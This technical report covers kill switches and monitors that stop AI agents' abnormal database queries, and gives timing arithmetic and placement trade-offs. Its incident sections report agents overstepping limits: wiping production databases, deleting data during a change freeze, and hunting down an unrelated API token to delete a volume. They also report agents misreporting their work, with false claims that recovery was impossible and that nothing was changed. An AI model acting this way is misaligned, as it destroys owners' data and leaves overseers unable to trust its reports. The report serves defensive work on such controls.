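# Kill switches that stop abnormal database queries by AI agents

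## What a database kill switch is and what it should stop

A database kill switch is software that monitors the commands sent to a database, detects when a sender's commands differ from what is normal for that sender, and stops the sender. In this report, the senders are AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. The database is a production database, the live one that a running service and its customers depend on. Companies give agents access to these databases so the agents can answer customers, correct records or compile reports. With the same access, an agent can also destroy the records or copy them out, often before a person could step in. For example, an agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds.

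One part of the kill switch detects abnormal queries. Another part, the circuit breaker, determines whether to stop the sender, blocks further commands and controls when access returns. A trip is the moment the breaker stops a sender, and a false trip is one that halts legitimate work.

### A support agent and its database

Take a company that runs an AI agent on its support desk. Customers' complaints sit in a table called `tickets`, one row for each complaint, and a second table, `customers`, holds names, addresses and payment details. When a customer writes in about ticket 48213, the agent sends this:

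`SELECT body, status FROM tickets WHERE id = 48213;`

A query, or statement, is one command sent to a database to read, change or delete data, or to change the database's structure. The `WHERE` clause limits the command to the rows that match. Without it, the command applies to every row in the table, and this omission causes many database accidents.

The agent sends its queries one at a time over a session, which is an open connection to the database. Opening a session takes time, so applications usually keep a set of them open, called a connection pool, and lend one to whichever user or agent needs it next. If twenty copies of the support agent share five sessions, two consecutive queries on the same session may well come from different copies.

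Every session runs under a role, a named identity with a set of permissions. In PostgreSQL, an open-source database, a role can act as a single user, a group of users, or both, according to PostgreSQL's *Database Roles*. If all twenty copies log in as `support_agent`, the database's records show all their activity under that one role, with nothing to tell the copies apart.

Some jobs need several statements to succeed or fail together. To close a ticket, for example, the agent must change its status and add a line to a history table. The agent therefore wraps the two statements in a transaction, which begins with `BEGIN`. `COMMIT` makes both changes permanent, and `ROLLBACK` cancels both. Other sessions cannot see either change until the commit, as PostgreSQL's *Transactions* explains with the example of a bank transfer.

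An agent need not open a transaction, however. PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* describes the default: each statement runs in a transaction of its own, which commits as soon as the statement ends successfully. Now let the agent forget the `WHERE` clause:

`UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed';`

If an agent runs a statement that closes every ticket in the company, `ROLLBACK` cannot reopen them once the statement has finished. A kill switch that interrupts the statement while it is still running can prevent this, because PostgreSQL undoes the changes made by a statement that fails partway. For a query that reads data, a rollback cannot take back rows the agent has already received.

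### Permissions, fixed limits and behaviour

Permissions limit what a role can do. The support role can read both tables and update `tickets`, but unless someone has granted it the right to delete rows, it cannot delete them, however the agent behaves. No detector can guarantee that, so narrowing permissions comes before monitoring.

The agent's role must be able to read any ticket because nobody knows in advance which customer will write, even though the agent needs only one row at a time. The permission check would also allow the agent to read all two million tickets, search them for passwords that customers have pasted into their complaints, or close every open case. The agent might do any of these because the model misread an instruction or because someone planted one in the text of a ticket.

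Researchers encountered this gap with human staff long before AI agents. *DEMIDS* (Chung, Gertz and Levitt, 1999) describes a system for detecting database misuse, especially by people with legitimate accounts. Its example is a bank teller whose normal work is to insert rows into a table of transactions. In one scenario, the teller starts reading customers' card numbers and expiry dates, which tighter permissions would prevent, since a teller who only enters transactions has no need to read them. In the other, the teller keeps inserting transactions into the same columns as before, but repeatedly sends the money to an account of the teller's choice. Tighter permissions would not help here, because the fraud uses exactly the access that the job requires. Chung and colleagues add that permissions stay loose even where they could be tighter because organisations often have imprecise security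 policies, or none that anybody knows of.

Fixed limits restrict how much a role can do. *Setting Account Resource Limits*, in the manual for MySQL, another common database, explains how an administrator can cap the queries, updates and connections an account makes in an hour, as well as its simultaneous connections. An account that reaches its hourly query cap can't run more queries until the hour is up. AWS's *statement_timeout* describes a time limit in Amazon Redshift, a cloud data warehouse, that stops any statement running longer than a set number of milliseconds. Both products leave these limits off by default.

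A cap on queries per hour can miss harmful queries and block legitimate ones. In a hypothetical example, twenty copies of the support agent each handle 30 tickets an hour with four queries per ticket, for a total of 2,400 queries an hour, and an administrator sets the cap at 3,000. A faulty copy can read 600 extra tickets in an hour, one by one, without exceeding the cap. If it reads the whole table at once, that counts as one query, and the statement that closed every ticket counts as one update. If an outage doubles the number of complaints, the agents need 4,800 queries an hour, and the cap interrupts their legitimate work. MySQL counts queries per account, not per client, so one runaway copy can also use up the allowance it shares with the other nineteen.

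Behavioural monitoring checks whether database activity is normal for the role, user or agent responsible for it. The monitor stores a profile of the queries each one normally sends and gives each new query or session an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from that profile. For example, the profile of `support_agent` might show that it fetches one ticket at a time by number, then looks up the customer who wrote it. A query that has no ticket number and returns two million rows departs from this profile in form and volume, though it breaks no permission or hourly cap.

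A monitor that looks for abnormal queries can stop legitimate ones and miss harmful ones. *Detecting Anomalous Access Patterns in Relational Databases* (Kamra, Terzi and Bertino, 2007) argues that access control alone cannot secure a database, but it also warns that an anomalous query need not be an attack, since someone dealing with an emergency will behave unusually for good reasons. Missing a harmful query matters just as much. If an agent closes the wrong ticket, its query looks exactly like the one that closes the right ticket, so a profile of normal queries cannot separate them.

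### A circuit breaker turned around

The circuit breaker comes from software engineering, where it has a different purpose. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his book *Release It*, and *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives a short implementation. An application that depends on a remote service, such as a payment processor, wraps its calls to that service in a breaker. In the article's code, the breaker allows each call a hundredth of a second and adds one to a failure count whenever a call runs out of time. A successful call resets the count to zero. At five failures the breaker trips, and further calls return an error immediately without going to the service (a more elaborate version tries the service again after a pause). This mainly protects the callers, because many callers waiting on an unresponsive service can exhaust their own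 resources and spread the failure. It also reduces the load on the service.

In a database kill switch, the breaker protects the service from its caller, so it needs a different trigger. The original breaker counts failures, but a harmful query usually succeeds. If an agent emptied ten tables with ten quick, successful statements, the counter in the article's code would stay at zero. The kill switch has to respond to abnormal queries, which are much harder to recognise than timeouts.

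A mistaken trip also does more harm. When a payment processor is down, most of the calls the breaker refuses would have failed anyway, but a false trip on a database refuses queries that would have worked while a customer waits for the answer. Finally, the original breaker runs inside the calling program, which benefits from it. A breaker meant to restrain an agent is of little use where the agent can edit or bypass it.

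### The harms to stop

A database kill switch should stop four kinds of harm, which differ in how much damage is done by the time a monitor detects the first bad statement.

| Harm | In the support example | After one statement | What stopping the agent then achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction or corruption | Closing every ticket with one `UPDATE` | Can be complete, once it commits | Prevents further changes; repair needs a backup or other record |
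| Bulk extraction | Copying out the `tickets` table | Can be complete, or can build up ticket by ticket | Keeps back the rows not yet sent |
| Reading outside the task | Looking up the payment details of a customer who has no open ticket | Often complete | Prevents the next look |
| Overload | Sending thousands of queries a minute | Usually builds up, though one very heavy query can be enough | Ends the harm, as the database recovers |

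Overload is the easiest case for a kill switch. Kamra and colleagues describe the query flood, in which a user sends so many queries that the database cannot serve anyone else. The flood is easy to measure, and the damage lasts about as long as the flood.

Corruption can be slow as well as sudden. The teller's diverted payments are small changes that each look plausible, but the repeated account number reveals them. A monitor that looks at a whole day's work would catch this pattern, while one that scores queries one at a time could miss it.

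A monitor that reads the log afterwards can only report harm that a single statement completes. Preventing that harm requires permissions or an inline check, which a query must pass before the database executes it. How much this matters depends on how often real losses come from a single statement. *Understanding and Selecting a Database Activity Monitoring Solution*, a 2008 white paper by Mogull, held that successful attacks rarely come down to one malicious query and that a sequence of events leads up to the damage. That is reasonable for an intruder, who has to find a way in, look around and gain privileges, and could be noticed at each step. It applies poorly to an agent, which starts with a working role and often a description of the tables. The agent's worst statement may be a mistake with nothing suspicious before it.

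An agent can also delete a database by a route not listed in the table, the cloud provider's infrastructure API, which is an interface for creating and deleting servers, storage and whole databases. An agent that holds the credentials for this API can delete the database without sending a query, so a monitor that watches queries will detect nothing until the queries stop.

### From audit logs to blocking

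The idea of comparing queries with a profile is more than 25 years old. DEMIDS, designed by Chung and colleagues, used the audit log, the database's record of who did what. A security officer chose which features to record. The software then grouped the records by user or role, built profiles during a training period when it assumed nobody misbehaved, and compared later activity with those profiles. A mismatch could raise an alarm with the officer, but the system did not stop any activity. Chung and colleagues tried building profiles from synthetic data but left testing the detector for later. In 2007, Kamra and colleagues published a design that analyzed queries before they ran and added a response component, which could alert an administrator, drop the query, or disable the role and disconnect the user.

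Companies were by then selling products of this sort as database activity monitoring, a name that Rich Mogull coined while at the research firm Gartner, according to Securosis' *Understanding and Selecting Database Security Platforms*. His white paper, which five vendors sponsored, put the market at about $40 million in 2006 and $60 million to $80 million in 2007. Mogull defined the products as tools that record all activity, including that of administrators, in real time or close to it, and raise alerts when someone violates a policy. Some could also block activity, but he thought neither the products nor the customers were mature enough to make blocking part of the name. Customers bought the products chiefly to satisfy auditors under American accounting law, and their own security initiatives were a distant third motive, which helps to explain why the products mostly recorded activity and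 rarely stopped it.

Secerno, a company that grew out of research at Oxford, took the opposite approach with DataWall, first released in 2006. DataWall derived a set of permitted statements from examples of an application's legitimate queries and blocked everything else. The University of Oxford's *Securing Data with Database Firewall* claims that in July 2008 no other system could block with zero false positives. However, the university was making a case for the value of its own research and reports no test to support the claim, and the 2013 outside review it quotes mentions only minimising false positives. Still, the approach made sense for applications, whose code tends to send the same forms of query every day. DataWall also blocked queries before they reached the database, as Securosis' *Oracle Buys Secerno* noted.

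Oracle (2010) announced in May of that year that it was buying Secerno. *Understanding and Selecting DAM 2.0* (Lane, 2011) reported that by November 2011 large vendors had bought six of the monitoring start-ups and annual revenues had passed $100 million. One of the designs it listed was a proxy, a program between the application and the database that could refuse a query, rewrite it into a safer one, or answer it from a stored copy of an earlier result. Secerno's technology is now part of Oracle's *Audit Vault and Database Firewall*, which the company advertises as able to profile an application's behaviour and block deviations from it.

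## How much time there is to stop the harm

A kill switch prevents a loss only if it finishes its work before the loss is complete. That work has three parts, and their times add up:

**time to observe + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm**

Timing starts when the database begins to execute the harmful query. Observing lasts until the monitor has a record of the query, and deciding lasts until the circuit breaker trips or a person decides that the sender must be stopped. Stopping lasts until the database has abandoned the running query and rejects the sender's next one. The time to harm depends partly on how much loss is too much, which the owner of the data has to decide. The limit may be a single row for payment details and a thousand rows for old tickets.

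The longest delay matters more than the average. If the monitor reads the database's log once a minute, a query that arrives at a random moment goes undetected for 30 seconds on average, but one that arrives just after a reading goes undetected for the full 60. If the log records queries only when they finish, the query's running time adds to the delay. An overloaded database may also slow the monitor and the stop command, so a breaker that takes two seconds under light load can take far longer during a flood of queries.

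### Harm that builds up

When an agent copies out rows or changes them one after another, the loss is the rate multiplied by the response time, which is the whole left side of the condition. The table compares the rates of the faulty support agent, which reads 600 extra tickets an hour, and an agent that copies 5,000 rows a second.

| Response time | Loss at 600 rows an hour | Loss at 5,000 rows a second |
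|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | Less than 1 row | 500 rows |
| 10 seconds | About 2 rows | 50,000 rows |
| 15 minutes | 150 rows | 4.5 million rows |

The last figure is more rows than the support database holds. Its `tickets` table has two million rows. At 5,000 rows a second, the agent copies them all in six minutes and 40 seconds, and stopping it after that doesn't protect any of them.

A company can use the same arithmetic to decide where to save time. If a person takes 15 minutes to respond, cutting the monitor's delay from ten seconds to one saves 45,000 rows, which is 1 percent of the loss. If the whole response is automatic and takes ten seconds, the same cut prevents 90 percent of the loss.

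The time available is the tolerable loss divided by the rate at which the agent extracts rows. A company that can accept the loss of 1,000 rows has a fifth of a second at 5,000 rows a second, which is little time to read logs. Limiting the agent's database role to 50 rows a second extends this to 20 seconds. The limit would hardly affect an agent that normally fetches one ticket at a time.

### Harm that one statement completes

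The time available to stop a single destructive statement is the time it takes to run, plus any wait before it commits. An `UPDATE` that closes two million tickets has to change each row, so it might run for 20 seconds, and a monitor that detects it within a few seconds can still have the database cancel it. `DROP TABLE tickets` is more destructive but can leave less time, because it removes the table as a whole and can finish in a fraction of a second, however many rows the table holds.

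Only a check before execution or before the commit can prevent this kind of harm. Cancelling the slow `UPDATE` works because it happens before the commit.

A check before execution examines the text of the statement. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) gives an example from Prisma 8, the latest version of a tool that manages a database's structure from an application's code. Developers can set it to refuse any `DELETE` that has no `WHERE` clause. A refused statement never runs, so it does no harm, but every legitimate query has to wait for the check. At five milliseconds a query, the check adds 20 milliseconds to the support agent's four queries per ticket, which no customer would notice. The check can miss harmful statements because the text doesn't always reveal the effect. For example, `DELETE FROM tickets WHERE id > 0` has a `WHERE` clause and still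 deletes every ticket.

A check before the commit can catch a statement that changes too many rows. A program between the agent and the database opens a transaction, runs the agent's statement inside it and reads how many rows the database reports as changed. If the agent normally changes one row and the count is two million, the program sends `ROLLBACK` instead of `COMMIT`. The agent must have no way to send its own `COMMIT`, and other clients that need the same rows have to wait until the program decides. PostgreSQL can roll back a `DROP TABLE`, but MySQL commits one automatically, so the program can't undo it.

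### Wipes that went through the database

In 2026 several developers reported that AI agents had wiped production databases with this kind of statement. The best documented case comes from Wisp, which sells software for managing websites. An agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was working in a leftover folder on a developer's machine, where an old settings file held owner-level credentials for the production database. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For the comparison, Prisma used a shadow database, a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address for both the database to inspect and the one to wipe.

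The agent's session transcript records the command at 14:32:39 UTC. The first new user account in the rebuilt database was created at 14:33:51, so Prisma dropped the tables and created empty ones within 72 seconds, possibly far fewer. A monitor that read the log once a minute might have recorded the statements only after they had finished.

Wisp's investigators found that PostgreSQL's counts of rows deleted from each table were close to zero, because Prisma had dropped the tables without deleting any rows first. A detector that watches for a surge in deleted rows would have missed the loss of the whole database. A check that refused `DROP` statements from that session before execution would have prevented the loss, as would a role with no right to drop tables.

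An agent made the same mistake on another developer's personal project on 28 July 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the agent, running Claude Opus 5, passed the production address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 of the project's tables. The entry is based on the developer's own report. The developer had given the agent access to production and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Madden, who writes for Prisma's maker, says the older versions wipe the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The manual warns against using the same address for both databases, but the command does not enforce this. Madden also mentions a case in which a request about a single field ended with 87 tables dropped, again because a settings file pointed at production.

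Madden thinks these are failures of tools more than of agents, and Prisma 8 removes the shadow database. He has a new version to promote, but his argument fits both wipes, because the command that destroyed the data had a name that suggests a comparison. He also concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that holds the credentials and opens its own connection.

### What the agent reports afterwards

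In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, which hosts and builds applications. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies even though he had declared a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported. heise's *Artificial intelligence* cites Lemkin's screenshots, in which the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission after the database appeared to be empty. According to Madden, commands of this type make the database match the structure in the code and delete whatever no longer fits. If Lemkin's script worked that way, it deleted the data through SQL, the language of database queries, and a check before execution could have blocked the deletion.

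The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, in a message that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data during development work. He said the company had backups with a one-click restore and had started to separate development databases from production ones. The Stack called the affair overblown and suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual before believing the agent.

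The false report affects the timing because someone who believes recovery is impossible may stop trying, or start rebuilding by hand over data that a restore would have recovered. An agent's report can also hide the damage entirely. Seconds before the command that wiped Wisp's database, the agent described its work as read-only checks, and right afterwards it reported that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing. If the monitor had relied on the agent to report its own errors, the time to observe would have lasted until a customer complained.

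### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second deletion at PocketOS happened in a different way. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records, and the cloud provider Railway hosted its database. The fullest description is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

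An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. It ran into credentials that didn't match and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. It had no credentials for that, so it searched for an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and says he didn't know it could do more. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's infrastructure API. The volume held the production database, and the API carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

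*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's version of events by Abdelwahab, confirms that the token was on the user's machine, that it had access to the entire account, and that the deletion immediately followed the request. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, while Abdelwahab says more limited tokens existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious. Only Crane gives the nine-second figure. Even a quick colleague couldn't have stepped in once the API had accepted the request, because it had no way to undo a deletion.

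The agent sent the call to Railway rather than through the database's query interface. A query monitor would have recorded ordinary traffic and then failed connections, and an inline check would have had nothing to examine.

Reports disagree on what PocketOS lost and for how long. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. So does OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary that adds "significant data loss". In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long he had gone without Railway telling him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the service from a three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. They spent that Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails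 while people arrived to collect cars. On 27 April Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) adds "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back. These accounts are consistent if three months of records were missing over the weekend and returned afterwards. The claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway, though Crane's message supports it.

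Part of the confusion was about the backups. Crane believed they had been deleted with the volume, because Railway stored them there. According to Abdelwahab, the request had made them look unavailable on the website, and Railway also keeps disaster backups in another location. Customers could hardly count on these, however. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made on the website.

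After the PocketOS case, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API. A request that used to destroy a volume at once now leaves two days for somebody to notice and cancel it. No improvement in detection could add as much time, and the delay works even if no monitor detects the request. The delay protects the data, but the service still goes down when the volume disappears, so people waiting for their cars are still affected.

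### An attack with a warning

A hostile agent may leave more time to stop the harm than a mistaken one. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig reconstructed from the attacker's captured commands. The attacker logged in to a MySQL server as its most powerful user, encrypted 1,342 configuration items, dropped the original tables, left a ransom note in a new one, and then dropped whole databases. The program displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the items by paying.

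Before any of this, the attacker spent about eight minutes testing whether the database could read and write files elsewhere on the server. Few applications send such queries. A monitor that recognised the first one would have had about that long to stop the session, which is ample time for software and just enough for an alert person. Mogull expected this sequence of events in 2008, but the wipe at Wisp had no comparable testing stage.

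Stopping a single query would not have helped much. When a login to an account it had created failed, the attacker sent a corrected version 31 seconds later. When the database rejected a command to drop one of its schemas because other tables depended on it, the attacker's next command disabled that check and tried again. Sysdig infers from this speed, and from the running commentary in the code, that a language model directed the attack. Sysdig sells detection software and has an interest in the finding, but the timings don't depend on whether the inference is right. A breaker that blocks one statement and leaves the session open may have to block another attempt within half a minute.

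### How fast people respond

Crane wrote that he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which is quick given that he first had to discover the loss and work out who could help. At 5,000 rows a second, an agent would have finished copying the support company's two million tickets more than three minutes before that. Crane then went 30 hours without an answer about recovery. The slow part of the human response was therefore on Railway's side, and he could not shorten it.

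Watching the agent work may not help much either. The developer who lost 22 tables wrote that the loss happened within ten minutes of trying the tool. A person who watches each command still has to recognise the dangerous one, and `prisma migrate diff` looks harmless.

These are single incidents, and response times vary with the hour and the staffing. The 15 minutes in the table are an assumption. They might include five minutes for an on-call engineer to answer the alert, five to reach a computer and log in, and five to judge whether the queries are a fault or an unusual but legitimate job. An engineer who did all of this in five minutes would still lose 1.5 million rows at the faster rate. To limit the loss to 50,000 rows, the engineer would have to stop the queries within ten seconds, which is barely enough time to read the alert.

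A company can calculate whether a person could stop a leak in time. If it tolerates the loss of 1,000 rows and its staff need 15 minutes to respond, a person can handle any leak slower than about one row a second. For faster leaks, software has to stop the agent before a person reviews the decision, and someone must have authorised it to do so in advance. If nobody looks at alerts for eight hours overnight, the limit falls to about two rows a minute. The faulty support agent, at ten rows a minute, would have read 4,800 tickets by morning.

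## Where to monitor queries and where to cut them off

How much a kill switch can do about a leak that is too fast for a person depends on where its monitor sits. When the support agent looks up a ticket, it passes a query to a tool, the code that runs queries on its behalf. The tool sends the query over the network, sometimes through a proxy, to the database engine, which parses and executes it. The engine may also write the query to an audit log. A company can put a monitor in the tool, the proxy, or the engine, or it can feed the monitor a copy of the log or the network traffic.

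### What each position can see

A monitor in the tool layer has access to the agent's task and can check that an agent working on ticket 48213 requests ticket 48213. *HarnessSQL* (2026) describes a tool that accepts one read-only statement at a time, opens the database in read-only mode and runs each query in its own process, so it can kill one query without affecting the others. The tool should determine what a query reads from the query itself, since the agent's description may be wrong. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) does this with a parser that lists every table and column in the query, though its test covered only nine exchanges with the database.

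A check in the query tool fails if the agent can open its own database connection. At Wisp, the agent ran Prisma from the command line and Prisma connected directly to the database, so its queries would have bypassed such a check. The system in *HarnessSQL* prevents this by removing the agent's command line, file access and other general tools.

A proxy receives every query from the clients that connect through it, whatever tool they use, as well as the rows the database returns. But Oracle (2026) acknowledges that monitoring the network alone cannot follow stored procedures, which are programs kept inside the database. If an agent sends `CALL tidy_up();`, the proxy receives that line but none of the `DELETE` statements the procedure runs. An agent with the database's address and password could also bypass the proxy, so Oracle recommends that the database reject every connection that doesn't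 come from the proxy.

A monitor inside the database engine can examine queries from every route, including stored procedures. Oracle claims that SQL Firewall, which is built into its database, does this for local and remote connections, encrypted or not. The engine also estimates how many rows a query will return and how much work it will take, in order to plan its execution. A check could use these estimates to refuse a query that would read two million rows. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) warns that language models turn requests into queries before any reliable check of how much work the queries will take. A proxy can get the same estimates from the database with the `EXPLAIN` command, but this requires an extra exchange.

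An audit log can hold more detail than a proxy receives. AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Aurora with Database Activity Streams* describes a feed that sends records from Aurora, a cloud database, to outside monitors in near real time. The records include the full text of each statement, the number of rows it changed, and any statements inside stored procedures, according to AWS's *Monitoring database activity streams*. The text can contain customers' data, so the log needs protection. Monitors that read this feed receive only a copy of each query, so they can't refuse the original.

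| Position | What a monitor there can examine | Can it stop a query before execution? | Delay per query | Routes that avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool layer or gateway | Query text, results, the agent's task | Yes | Small for a fixed rule, about half a second or more for a language model | Any connection opened outside the tool |
| Proxy | Query text, login, rows returned; estimated cost on request | Yes | About a tenth of a millisecond | Direct connections; statements inside stored procedures |
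| Database engine | Every query, its role and its estimated cost | Yes | About a tenth of a millisecond | An administrator can switch the check off |
| Audit log or network feed | Query text; in some logs, rows changed | No | Little or none | Whatever the log omits; for some network feeds, logins on the server itself |

Calls to the infrastructure API avoid all four, unless the gateway handles those calls as well.

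### One query, inline and in the log

Suppose a faulty support agent sends `SELECT body, status FROM tickets;`, which has no `WHERE` clause and would return two million rows. A proxy with an inline check receives the query before the database does. It finds no ticket number in the text, so it returns an error to the agent and never forwards the query. Results also pass through the proxy, so if the text had looked harmless, the proxy could still have closed the connection after the first 1,000 rows.

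With log-based monitoring, the amount of data an agent can copy before it is stopped depends on when the database writes the log record. PostgreSQL can log a statement when execution begins or when it ends. If it logs the query at the start, and the monitor needs one second to receive the record and another to cancel the query, an agent copying 5,000 rows a second gets about 10,000 rows. If it logs at the end, the agent already has the whole table when the record arrives. The early record can't include the number of rows, because the database hasn't produced them yet, so a monitor that acts on it has to rely on the query's text.

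A company can use both modes at once. IBM's Guardium, a commercial database monitor, intercepts database traffic with a program called S-TAP. IBM's *Blocking rule actions* explains that S-TAP can hold each request in a session until a verdict arrives, or pass requests on without delay. Administrators can change the default while the system is running. A company could check its AI agents' sessions inline and only record sessions from its older applications, whose queries rarely change.

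### The case for building detection into the engine

In his doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Mechanisms for database intrusion detection and response*, Kamra (2010) argues for putting the detector inside the database engine. If detection is part of query processing, an intruder cannot avoid it by finding another way into the database. The detector also moves with the database, whereas a company that hands its database to a cloud provider may have to give up its network monitor because the provider controls the network. Finally, an engine can respond more precisely, for example by suspending a single request.

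Kamra also lists weaknesses of the commercial monitors of the time. Network appliances generally missed administrators who logged in directly on the database server, and monitoring software on the server used some of the server's processor time and memory. He grants that products that run outside the database work with databases from several vendors and mostly don't interfere with the database itself.

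The argument about avoidance still holds, and it matters more with agents that can find credentials and open connections. The argument about the cloud is weaker now that AWS feeds Aurora's records to outside products, including Guardium, and Oracle describes its proxy as common in cloud environments. An engine check can even be harder to get in the cloud, because customers of a managed database usually cannot modify the engine and must wait for the provider to offer the check. Proxies are also no longer more limited in how they can respond, since they can refuse a statement or replace it with another.

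Companies may hesitate to change a production database even when they control it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) presents two checks that stop an agent working for one customer from accessing other customers' data, one in the database and one in the application. The deployment it measured used the application's check, and changes to the production database needed formal approval.

An agent with administrator rights may also be able to switch off an engine check. To address this risk with human administrators, Kamra designed a scheme in which several of them must approve a change to the rules for responding to anomalies.

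### A prototype in PostgreSQL

In 2007, Kamra began building his detector into PostgreSQL 8.3. PostgreSQL first turns the text of a query into a parse tree, a structured description of its parts. It then plans how to run the query, checks the sender's permissions and runs it. Kamra's detector examined the parse tree as soon as it was ready, so the query didn't have to be parsed twice. If the query looked more typical of another role than of the sender's, the detector passed it to a response component. Kamra also added code to the permission check that counted the tables and columns each role used, and PostgreSQL's existing statistics process stored these counts as profiles.

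To measure the overhead, he ran pgbench, a benchmarking tool that comes with PostgreSQL, for 60 seconds at a time and recorded how many transactions the database completed per second. Each transaction contained five `SELECT`, five `INSERT` and five `UPDATE` commands. The smallest database had 5 tables of 10 columns and the largest had 80 tables of 40 columns, with 100 rows in each table.

Detection took no more than about 120 microseconds per query. It stayed very fast with a simpler profile that counted how many columns of each table a query used. A more detailed profile tracked every column separately, so in the largest database the detector had to process 3,200 columns for every role, and detection became noticeably slower. The overhead on simple queries grew with the database but stayed below 40 percent, and it stayed below 30 percent for queries that combined several tables. Collecting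 the statistics added less than 16 percent.

These percentages depend on how long the queries take. A check of 120 microseconds adds 40 percent to a query that takes 300 microseconds, but only 0.6 percent to one that takes 20 milliseconds. Kamra concludes that the detector has no substantial effect on throughput, which fits the simpler profile better than the detailed one.

The prototype also did less work than a kill switch would have to do. It ignored the `WHERE` clause, so it could not have distinguished a query for one ticket from a query for all tickets. Kamra tested only two to six roles, and detection time rose with each added role because the detector compared every query with every role's profile. Twenty agents, each with its own role, would be well outside that range.

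### What checks cost today

Most of the newer figures come from vendors. Oracle says that in its internal tests, its proxy added less than 100 microseconds per statement at 100,000 transactions a second. It calls the overhead of the check inside its engine "negligible" but gives no number. IBM's *Firewall tab* warns that Guardium's blocking mode can slow performance and suggests using it only when necessary. It is plausible that Guardium adds more delay than Oracle's tools, because its program has to wait for a decision from a separate system.

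At 100 microseconds each, checks on the support agent's four queries per ticket would add less than half a millisecond. A more elaborate check can take thousands of times longer. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether an agent's tool calls were malicious. The small model Qwen3.5-4B took about 490 milliseconds and intercepted 94.3 to 95.8 percent of attacks. Llama-3.1-8B took 639 to 723 milliseconds and intercepted about 98 percent, but it flagged more than 37 percent of legitimate calls. Either model would add two to three seconds to a ticket. Customers might accept that wait, but a support desk couldn't work with Llama's rate of false alarms.

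*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that limits slow extraction of data but adds a much longer delay. The gateway runs each query, holds back the result and counts the pieces of data that are new to the agent's task. It releases the result only if the running total stays within an approved budget. An agent therefore can't escape the limit by splitting one large request into many small ones, and repeating a request doesn't add to the total. In Wu's tests, queries through the gateway took 21.8 to 144 times as long as direct ones. The gateway supports only part of SQL and accepted 55 percent of 40 test statements written by language models. It also works on fixed copies of the data made for reporting, so it would suit an agent that compiles a monthly report far better than one that answers customers.

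### Telling agents apart

The twenty copies of the support agent share one role and a pool of sessions, so neither the role nor the session identifies a copy. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a fault in a messaging system that connected through PgBouncer, a program that manages a connection pool. The system locked some records and then committed its transaction. After a commit, the pool can give the client's next statement a different session, and the attempt to release the lock failed. The repair kept the transaction open so that the system stayed on the same session. A monitor that treats each session as one sender wrongly assumes, as the original code did, that a client keeps the same session after a commit.

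Other setups make the agent even harder to identify. With Oracle's proxy, the database identifies the proxy as the client, whichever agent sent the query. In Pinto's study, the agent wrote SQL that a person then ran through a read-only proxy, so the database's records would attribute those queries to the person.

When twenty copies of an agent share a database role, a faulty copy is hard to detect. Each copy normally sends 120 of the role's 2,400 queries an hour. If one copy reads 600 extra tickets in an hour, with one query each, its own total rises sixfold, from 120 to 720, but the role's total rises by only 25 percent, which could just be a busy morning. The faulty copy is also hard to stop on its own, because disabling the `support_agent` role halts all twenty copies, which together handle 600 tickets an hour.

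The most direct remedy is to give each copy its own role, such as `support_agent_07`, with permissions inherited from a common group. The monitor can then keep a profile for each copy, and the circuit breaker can disable one while the other nineteen keep running. But a session opened for one role generally can't serve another, so the shared pool has to be split into twenty small ones. *DBTuneSuite* (2026) found that pooling cut delays about fourfold in MariaDB, a database derived from MySQL, and seemed critical with 500 simultaneous threads. Twenty copies with a session or two each are far below that scale, but losing the shared pool could noticeably slow a company that runs thousands of brief agents.

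Short-lived credentials can give each task its own login. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends giving agents identities separate from those of the people who launch them, with permissions for the task and credentials that expire. If the support agent receives a new credential for each ticket, the monitor can link every query to a ticket, and a stolen credential soon becomes useless. Expiry usually prevents new logins but leaves existing sessions open, so the breaker still has to close them.

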